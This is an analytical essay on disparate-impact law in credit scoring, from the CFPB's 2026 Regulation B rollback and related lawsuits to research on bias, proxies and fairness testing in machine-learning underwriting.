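The article's claim that government and lenders must fix scoring rests mainly on the Fair Housing Act. Rice and Swesnik argue that the act covers practices with a disparate impact. They also rely on section 808(d), which requires federal agencies, expressly including those that supervise financial institutions, to run their housing programs "affirmatively to further" fair housing. Citing a paper that Swesnik co-wrote for NFHA, they argue that this duty extends to banks that took federal rescue money after 2008. That argument lost most of its practical force once the banks repaid the money. The two court decisions they quote on the duty involved the federal housing department and New York City's housing authority, and neither was about credit scoring.

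The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit cards, car loans and business credit as well as housing loans. Congress passed it in 1974, originally to stop discrimination against women. From 1977 its implementing regulation, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test" borrowed from employment law.

A disparity alone does not violate either law. The old commentary on Regulation B allowed a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not meet as well, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Rice and Swesnik leave this out when they write that the government "must act to correct any disparate impact caused by credit scoring". A lender can defend a score by showing that it predicts default. The challenger then needs a less disparate model that works about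 as well, so the legal case depends on whether developers can find one. The FTC's economists looked for one in car insurance and failed to find it.

In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had objected that Texas was concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods. The Court relied on the act's wording and purpose, and on Congress having amended it in 1988 without disturbing the appeals courts' agreement that such claims were allowed. But the majority also required "robust causality," meaning that a plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity. Plaintiffs challenging a minimum credit score could easily identify the policy, but would find it harder to contest the lender's justification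 for it.

### The Bureau's rule and the suits against it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in 2012 it announced that it would use disparate impact to pursue lenders. On April 22, 2026, it reversed that position by issuing a revised Regulation B, effective July 21, which states that the act does not provide for disparate-impact claims. Lenders still may not use a neutral factor as a proxy if they designed or applied it intending to favor or disadvantage a protected group. The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It did not change the notices that explain to applicants why they were rejected.

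The Bureau's main reason was the wording of the statute, and it concluded that matching the regulation to that wording mattered more than people's reliance on the old interpretation. Supporters add a practical argument. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, contends that lenders used to face scrutiny even when they had not intentionally discriminated, and that they can now adopt machine-learning models with more confidence. It also predicts that lenders will focus on "actual discriminatory outcomes", which is odd because the Bureau no longer counts unequal outcomes without intent as a violation.

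NCLC replies that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. It cites a Senate committee report as evidence that Congress modeled this ban on the approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), one of the employment cases behind the effects test. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies jointly accepted claims based on that test, and Congress has since amended the act without objecting.

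The dispute depends on how much the exact words matter. In 2015 the Supreme Court gave weight to a phrase in the Fair Housing Act about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, because it refers to the results of an action. The credit act has no such phrase, and this is the Bureau's best point. Its opponents have a good answer in the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which also lacks the phrase. That section forbids lenders to "discriminate", much as the credit act does, and the Court still read it to cover disparate impact. The record of what Congress intended in the 1970s also favors the opponents, though judges now differ in how much weight they give committee reports. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, so they need not defer to either the Bureau's new interpretation or the one from 1977.

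NFHA sued first, in May 2026, in the federal court in Washington. According to NCLC's description of the complaint, NFHA challenges both the rule's substance and the way the Bureau made it. The public had 32 days to comment, the Bureau allegedly skipped a required review of effects on small businesses, and NFHA disputes the acting director's authority. NFHA did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

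On October 29 the National Urban League, which had led the 1976 suit against the bank regulators, filed the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Its co-plaintiff is an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts, where the case is in federal court. NCLC, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that the suit challenges all three changes to Regulation B.

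The rule changes less for mortgages, the focus of Rice and Swesnik's article, than for other credit. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the Fair Housing Act still covers loans secured by a home, including refinancing and home equity loans. The federal effects test is disappearing mainly for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. These debts supply much of the history in a credit file, so a mortgage applicant could still challenge a lender's use of a score but have no federal effects claim against the card issuers whose decisions helped produce it.

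### New Jersey and the housing department

State law can fill some of that gap. According to NCLC, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination laws. In May 2026, Maryland amended its fair housing law to cover discriminatory effects. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (NFHA, 2026).

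New Jersey has gone furthest, with a disparate impact rule that took effect in late 2025. Lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call it "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In early September 2026, the association asked a federal court to strike down the rule. It mainly argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

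A lender can shrink a racial gap without treating applicants differently by race. It can drop a requirement that predicts little, or choose whichever of two equally accurate models produces the smaller gap, and apply the result to everyone. This weakens the objection, but it is less settled whether choosing a model for its racial effects is itself a forbidden use of race. The Supreme Court recognized this tension in 2015 and responded by limiting disparate impact claims rather than abolishing them.

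The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has meanwhile moved to withdraw its own rule on disparate impact, which sets out what each side has to prove in such a case. HUD adopted the rule in February 2013 and revised it in 2020, after the Supreme Court's decision. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the revised version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 standard in 2023. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed deleting the standard, reasoning that case law had developed, that courts no longer owe its interpretation any deference and that judges should decide such questions.

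HUD also said its past rules presumed unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differed. But by its own summary of the regulation, a practice with unequal effects can be lawful if the defendant has a sufficient justification. The claim that deleting the regulation would not "affect any rights or obligations" is more accurate, at least formally, because the right to sue comes from the act. Plaintiffs would still lose a settled account of what each side must prove.

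HUD had not finalized the proposal by August 2026, when it reopened comments for 60 days, but only on a further plan to remove disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal housing money (HUD, 2026). In 2025 HUD also cut back the duty to further fair housing, on which Rice and Swesnik relied, so that local governments must do little more than make a general certification. Section 808(d) and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision are unchanged, and HUD cannot change either.

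## What the article anticipated about machine-learning underwriting

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact while lenders adopt machine-learning underwriting, which uses models that learn complex patterns from data. Rice and Swesnik wrote about conventional scorecards, which add up points for a fixed list of factors, but several of their criticisms have since become standard criticisms of machine-learning models.

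### Old claims in a new debate

Rice and Swesnik wrote that scoring systems "reflect the lending and finance systems producing the data" behind them. This applies to any model trained on past loans. If brokers steered some borrowers into loans that often failed, a neural network will learn from those failures just as a scorecard would.

Rice and Swesnik's warning that correlation is not cause matters more now, because machine learning makes it much easier to use variables that predict default for no apparent reason. Kesari (2025) contrasts rent and utility payments, which are obviously connected to repaying a loan, with an applicant's IP address, which has almost no connection. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score*, list social media activity, college grades and the time of day a person applies. Unexplained variables can still be useful predictors, but a lender who can't explain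 why a variable predicts default will also struggle to rule out that it is a proxy for race.

The problem of secrecy has changed more. FICO knows its formula and chooses not to publish it, whereas the developers of a complex model may not be able to say why it rejected someone, so publishing the formula would help very little. But automated prices are reproducible, and *Big Data and Discrimination*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, proposes that regulators use this to test pricing rules in advance ("ex ante"). A regulator could run the same applicants through two lenders' models and compare the results, which nobody could do with two loan officers. Such testing may be more useful than the disclosure Rice and Swesnik wanted, because a list of weights doesn't show how different groups would fare.

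Hurley and Adebayo make similar arguments in *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* (2016). They warn that a model may combine neutral facts into a proxy for race or gender, and that consumers can't contest scores they don't understand. They also worry about "creditworthiness by association", in which a person's family, religious or social ties affect their access to loans. In *The Scored Society* (2014), Citron and Pasquale had objected that the law covered credit histories but not how companies derived scores from them. The overlap doesn't show that any of these writers drew on Rice and Swesnik, because consumer and civil rights groups had been making similar complaints since at least the 2007 dispute over car insurance.

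In *All Data Is Not Credit Data*, a student note in the Columbia Law Review, Rodriguez (2020) cites the article repeatedly, adopts its analysis of the five FICO categories and then argues that artificial intelligence extends the same problems. She also repeats its account of the HOLC maps, an account that Fishback and colleagues challenged soon afterwards. CDIA, the credit bureaus' trade association, quotes the article's thesis on its *Topics and Issues* page on credit scores.

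Rice brought the argument into the debate over AI. In 2019, by then NFHA's president, she testified about credit bureaus to a House committee. Rodriguez cites that testimony for much of the same history. Rice co-wrote a fair lending agenda on AI for federal financial regulators in 2021 and a framework for auditing algorithms in 2022. She also sees AI as a way to widen access to credit, which fits the article's first proposed reform, using broader data.

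### More data and new proxies

The case for broader data is strong. Rodriguez cites a federal estimate that in 2010 about 26 million Americans had no credit record and another 19 million had records too limited to score. Black and Latino people were more likely than white people to be in either group. Upturn's 2014 report, *Knowing the Score*, accepted that some alternative data could give more people access to mainstream credit, but said that "fringe" alternative data had not been proven fair or predictive.

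Even Rice and Swesnik's suggestion of counting loans from churches carries some of this risk. A record that someone repaid a loan is fairly harmless and can help bring them into the credit system. But if it also names the church, a model can use it as a new proxy for the borrower's religion and perhaps their race.

Flexible models can also build proxies for race by combining variables that don't predict it individually. Suppose a lender records whether people apply in the evening and whether they use a prepaid phone. The numbers in this table are invented.

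| | Group 1 (100 people) | Group 2 (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| Evening application only | 10 | 40 |
| Prepaid phone only | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 10 |

In each group, half the people apply in the evening and half have prepaid phones, so neither trait alone helps predict an applicant's group. But of the 100 people with exactly one of the two traits, 80 belong to group 2.

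A simple scorecard can't single those people out, because if it adds risk points for an evening application and for a prepaid phone, people with both traits get the most points. A decision tree can, because it splits applicants by when they applied and then by phone type, and can treat phone type differently in each branch. The tree will use the pattern if that helps to predict default, for instance because group 2 defaults more often for reasons the other variables miss. A lender who checks each variable separately for a correlation with race won't detect the pattern.

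### Who gains from a more accurate model

A model can also widen racial gaps without inferring anyone's race. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared mortgage default predictions from logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, with those from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. According to Albanesi and Vamossy's summary in *Credit Scores* (2024), the random forest improved predictions for every group, but Black and white Hispanic borrowers lost standing relative to white and Asian borrowers. Fuster and colleagues also simulated a mortgage market in which machine learning expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups, according to Fang, Chen and Ansell's *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026).

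Fuster and colleagues attributed the uneven gains to the new model's flexibility. A model that fits a straight line to a curved relationship will be too lenient with some borrowers and too strict with others. A flexible model corrects both kinds of error, so a group that had benefited more from the lenient errors will fare worse.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson raised a different problem in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021). They argued that scores are less accurate for disadvantaged borrowers mainly because their credit files are often thin or record past delinquencies. If they are right, a better algorithm won't help much, because the files lack the information it needs.

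Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used Experian credit files for a million households from 2004 to 2015 and trained a model that combined a neural network with decision trees. Like a standard credit score, it predicted whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years, and it used only information that scores may legally use. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't default, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

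| Group | Standard credit score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.856 | 0.906 |
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| Minority borrowers | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other borrowers | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model cut the gap in accuracy between minority and other borrowers by more than half. It did about equally well on thin and thick files, while the standard score did much worse on thin ones. So Blattner and Nelson seem to have been too pessimistic about what an algorithm can extract from a poor file.

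The evidence is less clear on whether minority borrowers also move up the ranking. In the full sample, those who didn't default rose by about two percentiles, or 11 points on a credit score. But the files don't record race, so Albanesi and Vamossy counted people as minority borrowers if they lived in ZIP codes where Black and Hispanic people were the majority. When they matched some of the files to mortgage records that include race, Black and Hispanic borrowers, including those who didn't default, instead lost about one percentile relative to others.

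Albanesi and Vamossy think this is because people with mortgages are an unusual group. A mortgage improves a conventional score by adding to the borrower's mix of credit, which their model gives less weight. Their explanation is plausible, but the ZIP codes could also be part of the reason. Bakker and colleagues found that guessing race from ZIP codes had hidden a real difference in VantageScore's analysis. Fuster and colleagues also studied mortgages, so the two results are less contradictory than they first appear.

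The new model partly supports Rice and Swesnik's doubts about parts of the score. Length of history, new credit and types of credit together make up 35% of a FICO score but accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's rankings. The article's case against these categories rested on little more than inference, but the new model, which is more accurate, relies on them less. However, Rice and Swesnik also objected to amounts owed, which makes up 30% of a FICO score and accounted for 49% of the variation in the model's rankings. The comparison is rough because FICO's percentages come from its marketing and the model's from a statistical breakdown.

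### Automation and human bias

Defenders of automated lending point to bias in the human decisions it replaced. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, a Michigan Law Review article, recounts that scoring models spread in the 1970s in response to concerns about biased human assessments. The Countrywide allegations are a later example of the same problem. AFSA (2018), a trade group for consumer lenders, has promoted the argument that new scoring systems could bring affordable credit to people long shut out, and that overzealous enforcement puts this at risk. There is some evidence for the claim about bias in a study by Robert Bartlett and others, cited by Havard (2024). It found about a third less discrimination in loan pricing by fintech companies, which lend online with automated systems, though most of the discrimination remained.

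For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues obtained records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US fintech platform made in 2019, along with all the variables its model used. No human took part in approving or pricing the loans. The researchers compared how profitable the loans to each group were. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should yield about the same return, so an unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged it.

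Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their default rates. Its target returns were higher for Black and male borrowers, so it had not meant to accept less from riskier groups. The gaps also did not seem to come from some groups shopping around more skillfully.

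The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. A second model that included race and gender removed these errors. Fair lending law forbids using that model, which would have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

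This confirms the article's claim that neutral variables can have unequal effects, but here the error favored Black borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores erred in the same direction. The article's driving test analogy also fits poorly here, since everyone had the same kind of loan from the same lender. Unequal terms on other loans could still have left some borrowers with heavier debts.

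The audit is also relevant to the fear that models will reconstruct race from other variables. If the platform's variables had fully revealed who was Black, a flexible model could have corrected its error without data on race. Adding race made a difference, so the variables revealed it only partially at best. However, the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. The audit also tested prices rather than rejections, so a lender that unfairly rejected applicants could still pass.

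### How lenders search for a fairer model

Rice and Swesnik asked developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives but didn't describe how. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what lenders actually do. Every regulated lender in the study had a fair lending team, and the process usually went roughly as follows:

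1. The lender rates the model's risk. A model that approves or prices loans gets the deepest review.
2. Staff go through the variables. They remove race and other protected traits, look for close proxies and ask whether each variable has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists.
3. For most loans other than mortgages, the lender has no record of applicants' race, so the team estimates it from surnames and addresses.
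4. The team compares outcomes. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.8.
5. If the gap is large enough, the team looks for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap.
6. Executives decide whether to use it.

Lenders vary widely in how they carry out the search in step five. Most of the people interviewed described "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one variable, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has shrunk. This suits a scorecard with fifteen variables, but in a model with hundreds, the remaining variables can often supply the same information, and one engineer said the method no longer works. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest gap among those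 within 1 or 2% of the best performance. That search has a better chance of success than the FTC's three attempts with car insurance scores.

How much performance a lender will give up depends mostly on internal bargaining. Some accept no loss. One interviewee complained that modelers would treat a difference of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to narrow a racial gap. That criticism is fair, although a lender who accepts some decline over time might still prefer to start with the best model available.

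Lenders also worry that using race to reduce a gap would be intentional discrimination, so many withhold demographic data, and even test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see what was wrong with it. The same worry discourages lenders from using methods that build fairness into training.

Fang and colleagues offer a recent example of such a method. They measure how much rejected applicants' information would have to change for them to be approved. One applicant might need $200 more income, and another $400. In their mortgage data, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men, even when the model passed standard fairness tests. One version of their training method cut this gap by more than half with modest changes in the predictions. But it requires data on which applicants are women during training,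 and many lenders consider using that data too risky.

In the interviews, one lawyer said their bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, because it considered such data easy to justify and wasn't sure what it would change. Another lender compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and counted the model as low risk if it didn't make the disparities worse. Both lenders took for granted the data and history that Rice and Swesnik object to.

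The people interviewed said they did this work mainly because of government examiners, and much less because of lawsuits. Without the legal risk, one said, "we wouldn't even do this review." The interviews all took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact. Companies that only sell credit scores were never subject to these examinations, because fair lending law covers the lenders who use the scores.
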